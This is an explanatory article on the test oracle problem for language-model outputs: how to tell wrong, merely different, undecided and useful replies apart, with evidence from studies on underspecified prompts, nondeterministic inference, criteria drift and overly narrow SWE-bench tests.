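# The test oracle problem for language-model outputs: deciding whether a response is wrong, merely different, or useful

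## What is a test oracle, and why do language-model outputs often lack one?

A test oracle is anything used to judge whether a program's output is correct, such as a written specification, a reference answer, another program or a person. Software testers have known since the 1970s that such judgments are often hard to get, and they call the difficulty of getting a reliable one with acceptable effort and expense the oracle problem. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it a daily problem for many developers. People ask these models for summaries and advice, and such requests rarely have one right answer. When a reply is surprising, the developer has to work out whether it is a fault, an acceptable alternative, or something better than they had planned for.

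Every test has an input, an output and a verdict. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, explain these parts with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false". To judge that output, the tester needs some way of knowing the correct answer. The calendar rule provides it: years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Since 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400, it was not a leap year, and the function passes. The rule is the test oracle here, and it is a very good one because it gives a verdict for any year, is easy to apply, and is undisputed.

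Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending any oracle's verdict. For the leap year, that would be the calendar, but for a chatbot's summary of a news article, the answer is much less clear.

### The term and the kinds of oracle

The word "oracle" entered software testing with William Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). Howden described a theoretical approach, working out when testing can prove a program correct, and an empirical one, counting how often different testing strategies reveal the errors in a collection of programs. Both require a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. In 1981 Howden wrote that this could be tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, or informal descriptions of the design and requirements. The tester Michael Bolton quotes the passage in a DevelopSense post, "Oracles Are About Problems, Not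 Correctness", mainly to disagree with it.

Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* considers programs written to find answers that nobody knows. If a team writes software to compute a constant to more digits than anyone has reached before, there is no table to check the last digits against. Weyuker called such programs non-testable, but she thought testers could still catch some errors. A tester can often be sure that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a cosine of 4.2 must be wrong because the cosine of any angle lies between -1 and 1. Davis and Weyuker also proposed the pseudo-oracle, a second program that a different team writes for the same job. If the two programs disagree, at least one has a fault.

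The standard survey of the field, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), covers work from 1978 to 2012 and sorts oracles into four kinds. A specified oracle judges the program against a formal description of what it should do, such as a logical condition that must hold whenever a function finishes. These descriptions are scarce and go out of date. A derived oracle uses other material available to the project: documentation, an earlier version, a pseudo-oracle, or a metamorphic relation, which is a relation that should hold between the outputs for two related inputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies metamorphic relations to language models. An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the particular program and relies on general facts, such as that a crash is nearly always a fault.

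When none of these is adequate, a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues call the human the final source of oracle information, and they include both the work of writing oracles and the work of evaluating results. Of the 694 publications they collected, 317 dealt with specified oracles, 245 with derived ones, 76 with implicit ones, and only 56 with what to do when no automated oracle exists. These counts are rough because they come from keyword searches, but the smallest group clearly covered the situation that developers working with language models now face most often.

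### From one right output to many

A prompt is the text that a user or developer sends to the model. Sampling is the partly random choice of each next fragment of the reply, so one prompt can produce different replies. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine. A grader is the code, model or person that applies a test's criteria to an output. When the grader is a language model, developers call it an LLM judge. Mughal and Bilal point out that this term describes how a verdict was reached but not what it is based on.

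A function that sorts numbers must return 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2, and every other output is wrong. A tester can check the output without knowing the answer in advance by confirming that it is in ascending order and contains exactly the numbers that went in, because only one output meets both conditions.

A request to summarise an article has no such pair of conditions. Two people can write good summaries that share hardly a sentence. *References Matter* (2025) measured this overlap in three collections of texts, where each text had several human summaries. It compared each summary with the others for the same text using ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 100 how much wording two texts share in the same order. The averages for the three collections were about 29, 27 and 25. A test that required a score of 50 against one of these summaries would probably fail most of the others.

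Low overlap alone would not prove much, since some of those summaries might have been bad. But for the collection with the average overlap score of 27, three graduate students also rated the human summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the average ratings ranged from 4.2 to 4.7. So these summaries were good despite sharing little wording. When researchers compared summarising systems using scores that count shared wording, swapping one human reference summary for another often changed which system scored best. The results were more stable with measures that compare meaning.

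The four kinds of oracle are of limited use for judging a summary. Nobody has a formal specification of a good summary. An earlier version of the system can supply another summary for comparison, but a difference between the two may not indicate a fault. Comparison with a second, independent system has the same problem. If two programs for the leap-year function disagree, at least one is faulty, but two different summaries can both be acceptable. An implicit oracle will catch an empty reply or an error message.

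*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how little else it may catch. Ballı asked language models to write deliberately false answers in Turkish, to see whether other models could tell them from true ones. A setting meant for a different step cut off many of the false answers after a few words. One judging model appeared to do 32 percentage points worse in Turkish than in English on this damaged material. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and disappeared once the setting was corrected. Ballı found the fault by reading the raw answers, since none of the statistical checks exposed it.

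Broken answers were hard to identify because they can look just like short ones. The average length would have raised suspicion, and Ballı now recommends reporting lengths, but length does not show which short answers are broken. In a companion experiment, Ballı made false sentences mechanically by changing a number in a true one, and deliberately skipped the change in 20 of 50 cases. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20. This comparison could serve as an oracle for that one fault because each sentence had an original, which the free-form answers lacked.

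Sampling also complicates testing. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2026) that testers of earlier machine-learning systems could usually assume that a trained model gives the same output each time for the same input. With software built on language models, the reply to an identical prompt can change from run to run, even when the developer turns the randomness setting down to zero. A verdict on one reply therefore may not apply to the next. The problem is worse for agents, because their tools and surroundings also vary.

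Some language-model outputs do have an oracle. One example in Dobslaw and colleagues is a system that reads a problem report from a software project and returns one of four labels: bug, feature, invalid or duplicate. A tester can compare that label with the one a project maintainer chose. A single reply can also have an oracle for one property and none for another. Another example in the paper is a request for code that reads a certain type of file, with comments and "telling" variable names. A machine can check whether the code is valid Python, but whether the names are telling is a matter of judgment.

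### Wrong, merely different, undecided, useful

Set notation helps distinguish the possible verdicts. For a given input, let V be the set of all outputs a system could give. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write S\* for the acceptable set, the outputs in V that meet the requirement. Let R be the set of outputs the test actually accepts, which they write as Ŝ. In a perfect test, R equals S\*.

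An output outside S\* is wrong. An output inside S\* that departs from the expected output, the one the test's author had in mind, is merely different. Neither definition mentions R, because a test can misjudge either sort:

- A false rejection is an output in S\* but outside R. It was acceptable and the test failed it.
- A false acceptance is an output in R but outside S\*. It was unacceptable and the test passed it.

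Barr and colleagues use matching terms for the oracle as a whole. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right (R ⊆ S\*), which rules out false acceptances. It is complete if it accepts everything that is right (S\* ⊆ R), which rules out false rejections. Either property is easy to get without the other. For example, a test that accepts only one known good summary, word for word, is sound, and a test that accepts every reply is complete. They write that, in general, an oracle cannot be both.

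Chen and colleagues use two fractions to measure how far a test falls short. Recall is the share of acceptable outputs that the test accepts, |R ∩ S\*| / |S\*|. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are acceptable, |R ∩ S\*| / |R|. Suppose ten dishes would satisfy a request, and a test accepts four of them plus one that would not. Its recall is 4/10 and its precision is 4/5. Nobody can list S\* for free text, so a tester has to estimate recall from examples. A reviewer reading a list of accepted answers can also spot a wrong entry more easily than a missing good one, because the reviewer has to think of the missing answer first.

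So far S\* has been a definite set, even if nobody can write it down. Barr and colleagues make the same assumption when they define a "ground truth" oracle, an imaginary one that always gives the right answer. The assumption is safe for a digit of a mathematical constant, but it may not be for a chatbot's reply, because what counts as acceptable depends on what somebody wants, and that person may never have considered the case. Dobslaw and colleagues report that developers often start with only a vague idea of what to test, and revise their prompts and tests together as they see what the system does. If nobody has settled whether an output belongs to S\*, the verdict is undecided, which is different from being unchecked. A summary with a false date is wrong even before anyone looks the date up, but an undecided case stays undecided until somebody chooses whether to accept the output.

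Barr and colleagues allow that, philosophically, one could treat human oracles as correct, which would make correctness a subjective assessment. Testers with long experience of human oracles tend to trust them less. Cem Kaner's essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristic devices that sometimes point to the wrong decision, and Bolton's post on DevelopSense adds that even a dependable expert forgets things. Both positions are reasonable if we separate setting a requirement from judging outputs against it. A person with the authority to set a requirement can settle what belongs to S\* but still misjudge whether an output meets it, for example when tired by the 200th output.

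Whether an output is useful, in the sense of serving someone's purpose, is a separate judgment. Bolton's disagreement with Howden is partly about this. A calculator that works out 2 + 2 but shows the 4 in white on a white background has computed correctly, yet its user can't read the answer. A desktop clock that is always a fraction of a second off is inaccurate, but nobody minds. Bolton concludes that an oracle is best seen as a means of recognising a problem. Neither example rules out an acceptable set of outputs, provided that membership depends on the requirement and not on arithmetic alone, since any sensible requirements would include a visible answer for the calculator and allow a small error in the clock. The objection still holds in one respect, because an output can meet every written requirement and still be of little use to the person who receives it.

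In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), headache specialists read summaries of medical research without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. They scored correctness out of ten, deducting points for errors, and rated usefulness separately. Llama 3.1 scored higher than GPT-4o on correctness (8.56 to 8.16) but lower on usefulness (6.12 to 6.60). These gaps are small and the researchers did not test the two models against each other, so the reversal could be chance. One specialist's comment is clearer evidence that the two qualities can differ. This specialist correctly identified the human expert's summary but thought GPT-4o's was "perhaps more useful as it gave dosing ranges".

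### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a recipe app for a vegetarian dinner from eggs, rice and spinach. The test writer has fried rice in mind and writes a check that passes any reply containing the words "fried rice". R, the set of replies that pass, is therefore every reply containing those words, which differs from the set of good recipes for fried rice.

| Reply | In S\*? | In R? | Verdict |
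|---|---|---|---|
| Fried rice with egg and spinach | Yes | Yes | Acceptable, and the expected output |
| Spinach omelette with rice | Yes | No | Merely different; a false rejection |
| Roast chicken with rice | No | No | Wrong, and the test fails it |
| Chicken fried rice | No | Yes | Wrong; a false acceptance |
| "Does anyone have allergies?" | Not settled | No | Undecided |

The omelette is a vegetarian dinner that uses all three ingredients. The test is at fault because its author treated one good idea as the requirement. A better check would accept any meatless dish that uses the ingredients, so the omelette would pass even though it differs from what the author expected. An acceptable response that differs from the expected output is falsely rejected only if the test fails it.

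Both chicken dishes are wrong because the user asked for a vegetarian meal. A meat eater might cook one and enjoy it, which would make the recipe useful to that person but still not an acceptable answer to this request. The check rejects the roast chicken only because that response happens to lack the two words the check looks for. It doesn't test for meat, so it accepts the chicken fried rice.

The question about allergies is the hard case because the user asked for a dinner and the reply does not suggest one. The team's requirement determines whether the reply is wrong. If the app may ask one question before it suggests a dish, the reply belongs to S\* and the test falsely rejected it. If the app must give a recipe at once, the reply is wrong and the test correctly rejected it. The reply may be very useful to someone cooking for a guest with a sesame allergy, but irritating to someone who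 told the app about their allergies yesterday. The team can consider those reactions when it sets the requirement, but they do not determine the requirement on their own.

Even the expected output is less clearly correct than the table suggests. Fried rice needs oil, and many recipes call for soy sauce. If "from eggs, rice and spinach" means only those three ingredients, the expected output falls outside S\*. Most cooks would allow the oil, but a user who has no other ingredients might not accept a recipe that needs it.

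## Why can developers often not tell whether an output is wrong?

In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025) studied 21 teams on a third-year software course, each of which had to build and deploy an app based on a language model. The apps were much like the invented recipe app. Some suggested recipes from the ingredients a user had, while others estimated calories, recommended films or managed a digital wardrobe. At the end of the course, each student wrote a report on how their team had tested its app, and the researchers analysed all 99 reports.

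Most of the testing was manual. The most common kind was exploratory testing, in which a tester tries varied inputs with some goal in mind and looks at the outputs. Ad hoc testing, which has no plan and usually leaves no record, was the second most common. Fewer teams wrote test cases in advance. Some used automated unit tests, mostly for the ordinary code that prepared the model's input or read its reply, and even fewer ran automated tests of whether the parts of the app worked together. Most teams combined several of these methods.

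Some students found it hard to decide whether an output was incorrect or merely unexpected. They debated which variations to accept, changed their tests to match, and often left the decision to whoever reviewed the outputs manually. Magalhaes and colleagues recommend allowing for this uncertainty through manual review, collaborative evaluation and fixed checkpoints.

The study offers less evidence for this doubt than for its other findings. The researchers quote students on every type of testing and on five main challenges, but they quote nobody on being unable to tell a wrong output from an unexpected one. They also don't count how often this happened, attributing the difficulty to "some participants" in one passage and saying it arose "in many cases" in another. ChatGPT picked out the relevant statements from the reports before two researchers checked them, so the analysis may lack any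 that it overlooked. The students were also beginners on a single course, writing for a mark, and their 99 reports covered 21 projects, so the reports are not 99 independent cases.

Still, some of the quotations show how such a doubt could arise. One student complained that the model "would suggest the same outfit every single time", whatever the prompt. The outfit might have been a good one, and a tester who looked at a single reply would have had no reason to fail it, because the fault was the repetition.

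Professionals describe similar trouble. Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026, *Results-Actionability Gap*) interviewed 19 people who worked on products such as clinical documentation, legal research tools and voice assistants for cars. Thirteen of them struggled to define what to measure or what would count as good. One participant explained that a standard of "appropriate content" that works elsewhere, such as a list of banned words, fails for a music catalogue because the lyrics contain every bad word and one of the artists is called Child Abuse.

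Seventeen of the 19 also had what van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap: they had evaluation results but couldn't turn them into improvements. Many products combine a model with a retrieval step, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. When such a product does badly, the cause could be the wording of the prompt, the retrieval step, the model, one of many settings, or some combination. One participant asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how well its answers are supported by the retrieved documents. The best reply was that they would "monitor for trends".

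Developers probably find it harder to tell whether an output is wrong when they can't tell what caused it. In ordinary software, a developer who suspects an output can look for the line of code that produced it, and finding a mistake there usually confirms the suspicion. The students often started this way too, ruling out errors in their own code before they blamed the model. With a language model, there may be no such mistake to find, so the developer can't confirm the suspicion this way.

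The interviews are also limited because people described their own practices, and the researchers recruited them through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, which may have favoured people who already cared about evaluation. But the two studies cover very different developers and report much the same difficulty, which has at least five causes.

### What the prompt leaves out

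Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to plan a seven-day trip to China in July, and it replies with a good itinerary that doesn't mention visas. The developer's instructions describe the assistant's tone and tell it to avoid handling bookings, but they don't mention visas either, so the developer can't use them to decide whether the omission is a fault.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use this example in *What Prompts Don't Say* to explain underspecification. A prompt is underspecified when it omits requirements that matter, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. The researchers drew up 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task. They measured how often the outputs of three models (Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini) met each requirement,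 stated or not. Small programs and LLM judges checked the outputs, and in a sample the LLM judges agreed with human graders 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of the cases where a prompt omitted a requirement, the outputs met it anyway more than 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a short summary, at 70.7%. It was only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. A weather warning is one of these, and a visa reminder, which matters only for trips abroad, would be another.

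This partial success makes the omissions hard to notice. A developer who sees a visa reminder in every test has no reason to write the requirement down, but a model update may remove the reminder. When Yang and colleagues moved from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim if the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text. Over several updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. A developer comparing old and new outputs would see an obvious change but find no written requirement that the new outputs broke.

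Judging outputs was easier in the experiment than it is for a developer, because Yang and colleagues had the full list of 60 requirements. They could give a verdict on any output, including one from a prompt that left a requirement out. A team that knows it wants visa reminders can do the same, even if it forgot to ask the model for them. But if nobody on the team has thought about visas, there is no requirement to judge the reply against, and the case is undecided. Even the list of 60 was partly a matter of opinion, because three annotators chose the requirements they thought important, and a single vote was enough to keep one.

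Putting every requirement into the prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. Yang and colleagues found that when a prompt stated only one requirement, the outputs met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 stated together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, as when a product description had to be easy to skim and also follow other formatting rules. Others were met much less often for no obvious reason. For example, GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably handle longer lists better. But even with a better model, somebody has to decide which of two incompatible requirements takes priority.

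### Replies that change between runs

Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the same prompt should give the same reply every time. In practice it often doesn't, and researchers worked out much of the reason in 2025.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post Thinking Machines Lab published in September of that year, describes giving one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are right,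 and a test that required "Queens" there would have rejected eight true statements.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, because rounding loses the 0.1 as soon as the computer adds it to the huge number.
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1, because the huge numbers cancel first.

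A model calculates its probabilities using many long sums. To save time, a server batches requests from several users, and the batch size affects how the software divides those sums. The amount of other traffic on the server can therefore change the last digits of a probability.

Usually this makes no difference, but sometimes two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one run the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two replies therefore had different words at that point, and every later token depended on them.

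These small differences can change whether the final answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 setups, which differed in the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size. Accuracy varied most for a small reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the setups, but on a different set of mathematics problems it varied by only about one point. The variation almost vanished when the researchers stored numbers with 32 bits instead of 16.

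The two groups disagree about why the order of the sums varies. Yuan and colleagues write that it depends on the timing of calculations that run in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage with this explanation and rejects it, because a processor can repeat the same multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result. The lab attributes the variation to changes in the batch. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues don't settle the question, because they changed the batch size and the hardware on purpose, but the repeated multiplication is good evidence for the lab's view. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) follows the lab and adds that fixing the random seed, the number that starts off the software's random choices, makes the sampling repeatable but does not affect rounding. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a result consistent with this.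 Across thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, outputs still diverged occasionally, mostly at a small number of token positions.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman came out the same. The change made the system slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models. But a developer who uses a model through a provider's service can't make this change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still described the variation as a current problem, large enough to invalidate benchmark results.

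Variation between runs makes the system harder to judge, but not an individual reply. A statement about Feynman's birthplace is true or false however many other versions exist. But a developer who sees a bad reply, edits the prompt and then gets a good one can't tell whether the edit helped or the next run would have been better anyway. One of the students wrote that bugs in the model's responses were sometimes hard for another person to re-create, and one interviewee described outputs that worked "two times in five". An aggregated oracle, which bases its verdict on several runs of the same input, solves part of this problem.

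### The same mistake every time

Several research groups have built tools that treat agreement among a model's replies as a good sign and disagreement as a reason for suspicion. These tools ask a model for the same program several times and compare how the resulting programs behave. If the programs behave differently, the tools report that the task was ambiguous or that the model probably made a mistake.

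Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, show how comparing a model's repeated answers can fail to reveal an error. One task in a popular set of programming problems asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. On every attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function that returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal. The task's tests expected the largest whole number. A developer who compared ten of these programs would have seen no sign of a problem, because they all matched.

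Richter and Papadakis asked three models for ten programs per task and grouped together programs that gave the same results on all the test inputs. If all ten fell into one group, the model had collapsed onto a single interpretation of the task. If none of those ten passed the task's tests, they called it detrimental semantic collapse. This happened in about 3% of tasks in one well-known benchmark, 10% to 16% in another and 18% to 32% in a third, which uses harder competition problems. The rate was 23% to 55% on versions of the second benchmark's tasks that other teams had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

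The flaws had almost no effect on the competition problems, where the rate stayed the same or fell slightly. The models probably repeated mistakes there because the problems were hard, which clearer wording would not change. Since the flaws were artificial, the increases on the other benchmarks may not match what happens with descriptions that developers write.

The word "wrong" is also ambiguous here. Richter and Papadakis define an underspecified description as one that allows several feasible programs, but they count only the program that the benchmark's author intended as correct. "Maximum value" can fairly be read as the largest number of any kind, so whether Claude's function is acceptable depends on whether the requirement is what the author wrote or what the author meant. The rates therefore measure how often agreement between runs hides a mismatch with the author's intention, and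 some of the programs counted as failures may be good answers to the description as written.

Running the model more times helps reveal other interpretations, but slowly. If a model produces some other interpretation with probability p, the chance that it never appears in k independent runs is (1 − p)ᵏ. An interpretation that appears one time in ten therefore has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of being missing from ten runs. To be 95% confident that any unseen interpretation has a probability below 1%, a developer needs about 300 runs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks in the second benchmark, compared with about $13 for ten runs each. Even then, the developer would know only that the model nearly always gives the same interpretation, which might still be wrong.

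Clarifying questions have the same limit if the system asks them only when its programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated such conversations, with another language model playing a user who knew the intended program. On the ambiguous tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, but on 23% of the tasks it returned a wrong program without asking a question. The questions it did ask sometimes failed to address the main mistake. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists and not about the bigger mistake they share.

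### Standards that shift as people read

Doubt about an output can come not only from the prompt or the model but also from the person judging it, whose standards can change during the work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners try to build a set of automated checks with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and chooses the checks that best match those marks. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets.

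The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria by marking outputs. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, began by failing any list that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass lists of mostly proper nouns.

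Hashtags caused a similar problem. The instructions told the model not to extract them, but one participant noticed that some outputs dropped only the "#", turning "#Nike" into "Nike". This participant had not considered before whether that was a failure and began to rethink the rule, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others disagreed: one wanted Nike left out altogether, and the other wanted it included without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character and so matched only the second person's view.

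A change of standard can improve the requirement or merely accommodate the model's mistakes. Someone who sees "Nike" in a list and realises that the rule never covered it has found a gap in the requirement. Someone who relaxes "all" to "most" after watching a model fail at "all" may have realised that the strict rule was unnecessary, or may just have got used to the model's mistakes. The marks look identical in either case, so telling them apart requires asking what the product needs.

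Drift also makes marks from different parts of a session hard to compare. Several participants went back and changed their earlier marks. Another twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, despite not believing it was bad. Such marks give the tool false examples of what the person wants.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. This is a strong claim to base on nine people who used the tool for at most 40 minutes. Most worked on a task the researchers had supplied, so they may have started with weaker opinions than they would have about their own products. Van der Maden and colleagues' interviews with people working on their own products give the claim some support. One said "I don't know what good looks like" before a release. Another kept adding to a list of quality markers by asking what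 exactly had seemed good or bad about particular outputs. Some criteria, such as a limit on length or a ban on personal data, can still be clear from the start.

### Reviewers who cannot tell

A reviewer may have a firm standard and still be unable to apply it. Five of the nine participants in the EvalGen study didn't trust their own marks on some criteria, such as whether an output stayed under a word limit. A short program can count words better than a person, but no such program exists for many other judgments.

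Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on a system that produces reports from clinical conversations, where a single wrong word can reverse the meaning of the whole report. A developer without medical training could find such a report fluent and sensible and miss the wrong word. Some of the student teams were in a similar position, because they had studied software but their apps gave advice on diet and exercise. Whether a clinical report matches what the patient said is a matter of fact, but the person reading it may not be able to tell.

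Experts can supply the missing knowledge, and 15 of the 19 interviewees described working with them. Lawyers checked legal answers, for example, and interior designers scored the accuracy of a retail product. But three interviewees said that specialists were expensive to recruit, and one reported that staff inside the company found the work boring. The expert's verdict also has to be specific. An interviewee who worked on legal research said that a thumbs-down was of little use there because it doesn't show which of several ways an answer went wrong.

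Reviewers can also know too little about the people who will use the product. One team showed its training chatbot to a young Black woman, who said it seemed "really patronizing", which nobody on the team had noticed. Another interviewee recalled a user who was delighted by what the engineers thought was a bug. More technical expertise would not have helped in either case, because the engineers were judging how a reply would seem to someone unlike themselves.

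An experiment in *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much the choice of judge can matter. LLM judges compared pairs of models' answers to programming problems and decided which answer would suit a described user better. When they compared GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on the same problems, one of the two models won 3% of the comparisons for a beginner and 91% for an advanced user. Real beginners might have chosen differently from the simulated ones, and the judges were comparing preferences, not looking for errors. The researchers also surveyed 51 mostly technical users, of whom 92% said they judged outputs on correctness, but 59% also chose clarity and 41% chose how well an output fitted their work. A reviewer who is sure that an answer is correct may therefore still not know whether it is good enough for the person who asked.

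### What a better specification would fix

A better specification would help most with underspecification. Once the team has decided that replies about trips abroad need a visa reminder, a tester can fail a reply that lacks one. The team can leave part of the specification out of the prompt, which is useful because long lists of instructions can make outputs worse. Yang and colleagues kept the full list for testing and used a search program to choose which requirements to include in the prompt. Compared with prompts that stated 19 requirements, this raised the share of requirements met by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

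Clearer descriptions would also reduce semantic collapse, but only where the description caused it. The words "largest whole number" would probably have corrected Claude's function, but the developer would first have to know that the original wording was ambiguous, and ten identical programs would not have revealed that. Where a model repeats an error because the problem is hard, as seems to happen with the competition problems, a clearer description would not fix the error but would make it easier to recognise.

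A specification can settle which differences between replies matter. If a reply must correctly state where Feynman was born, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" both pass, and the tester can ignore the difference. Replies would still vary, because a specification doesn't change how a server rounds its numbers. It also wouldn't show the developer whether an edit to the prompt had helped, or which part of the product caused a failure.

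Criteria drift would continue, because people discover some of their requirements only by reading outputs. The team can record each new decision so that the next reviewer doesn't have to start again, but it then has to recheck the outputs it marked under the old rule. When the problem is missing knowledge, a specification can name the intended user, which might have led the chatbot team to ask such a person sooner. It can also require every clinical report to be accurate, but a reviewer who doesn't know what the patient said still can't tell whether a particular report is accurate.

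## How often do tests reject correct outputs?

Researchers have measured false rejection rates from close to zero to more than half, depending on the test. Most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, because an auditor can run a rejected program or work through a rejected answer to show that it was right. Researchers also count different things. Many count tests that would reject at least one correct output, though such a test may still pass most of the correct outputs it receives. Others count the correct outputs that a test actually rejected.

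### Tests that demand one particular fix

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent gets an issue (a report of a problem in the software) and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some of them fail on the old code and must pass on the new code, and the rest check that everything that used to work still does. The project's programmers wrote the tests to confirm that their own fix worked, so the tests may reject other correct fixes.

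OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two attempts to find the unfair tasks. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Progress on these slowed at around 80%, so OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

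In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they enforced details of one particular solution. One issue asked for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams would show the type of each value. The programmers who made the change added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that draws the right diagrams but gives the function another name fails with an import error before the tests check the diagrams.

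In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests were too broad because they checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, a single set of changes to sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, fixed three bugs in one function. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the bug described and still failed the tests. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had other kinds of faults.

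The pylint patch is a clear case of an output that is merely different. The sympy patch is harder to classify, because the project wanted all three repairs and this patch makes only one. It is acceptable if judged against the description the agent received, which seems the fair way to judge the agent.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests can cause such failures, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, so even if the 362 tasks OpenAI did not choose were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would have a material fault.

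### The rest of the benchmark

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks using two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They gave each model the issue and the tests, and asked whether the tests would pass every correct fix written by competent developers who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. A task counted as overspecified if both models answered no, which happened for 117 tasks (23%). On tasks that earlier evidence had sorted into good and bad, this method caught 89% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. Those were clear cases, so the models may do worse on borderline tasks.

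One of the flagged tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A date form crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, and the only change requested in the issue was to stop the crash. The test passes only if the form returns exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returned whatever the user typed, as the form already does with other invalid dates, would be reasonable but would fail the test.

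A model may judge a test unfair even if no correct patch has failed it, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, removing only requirements that the issue didn't specify. They kept a loosened test only if it still rejected the unrepaired code and accepted both the original fix and the patches that had passed before. They then ran the loosened tests on 2,186 patches from the 30 highest-scoring entries that had failed the original tests without breaking existing behaviour, and 61% of these patches passed.

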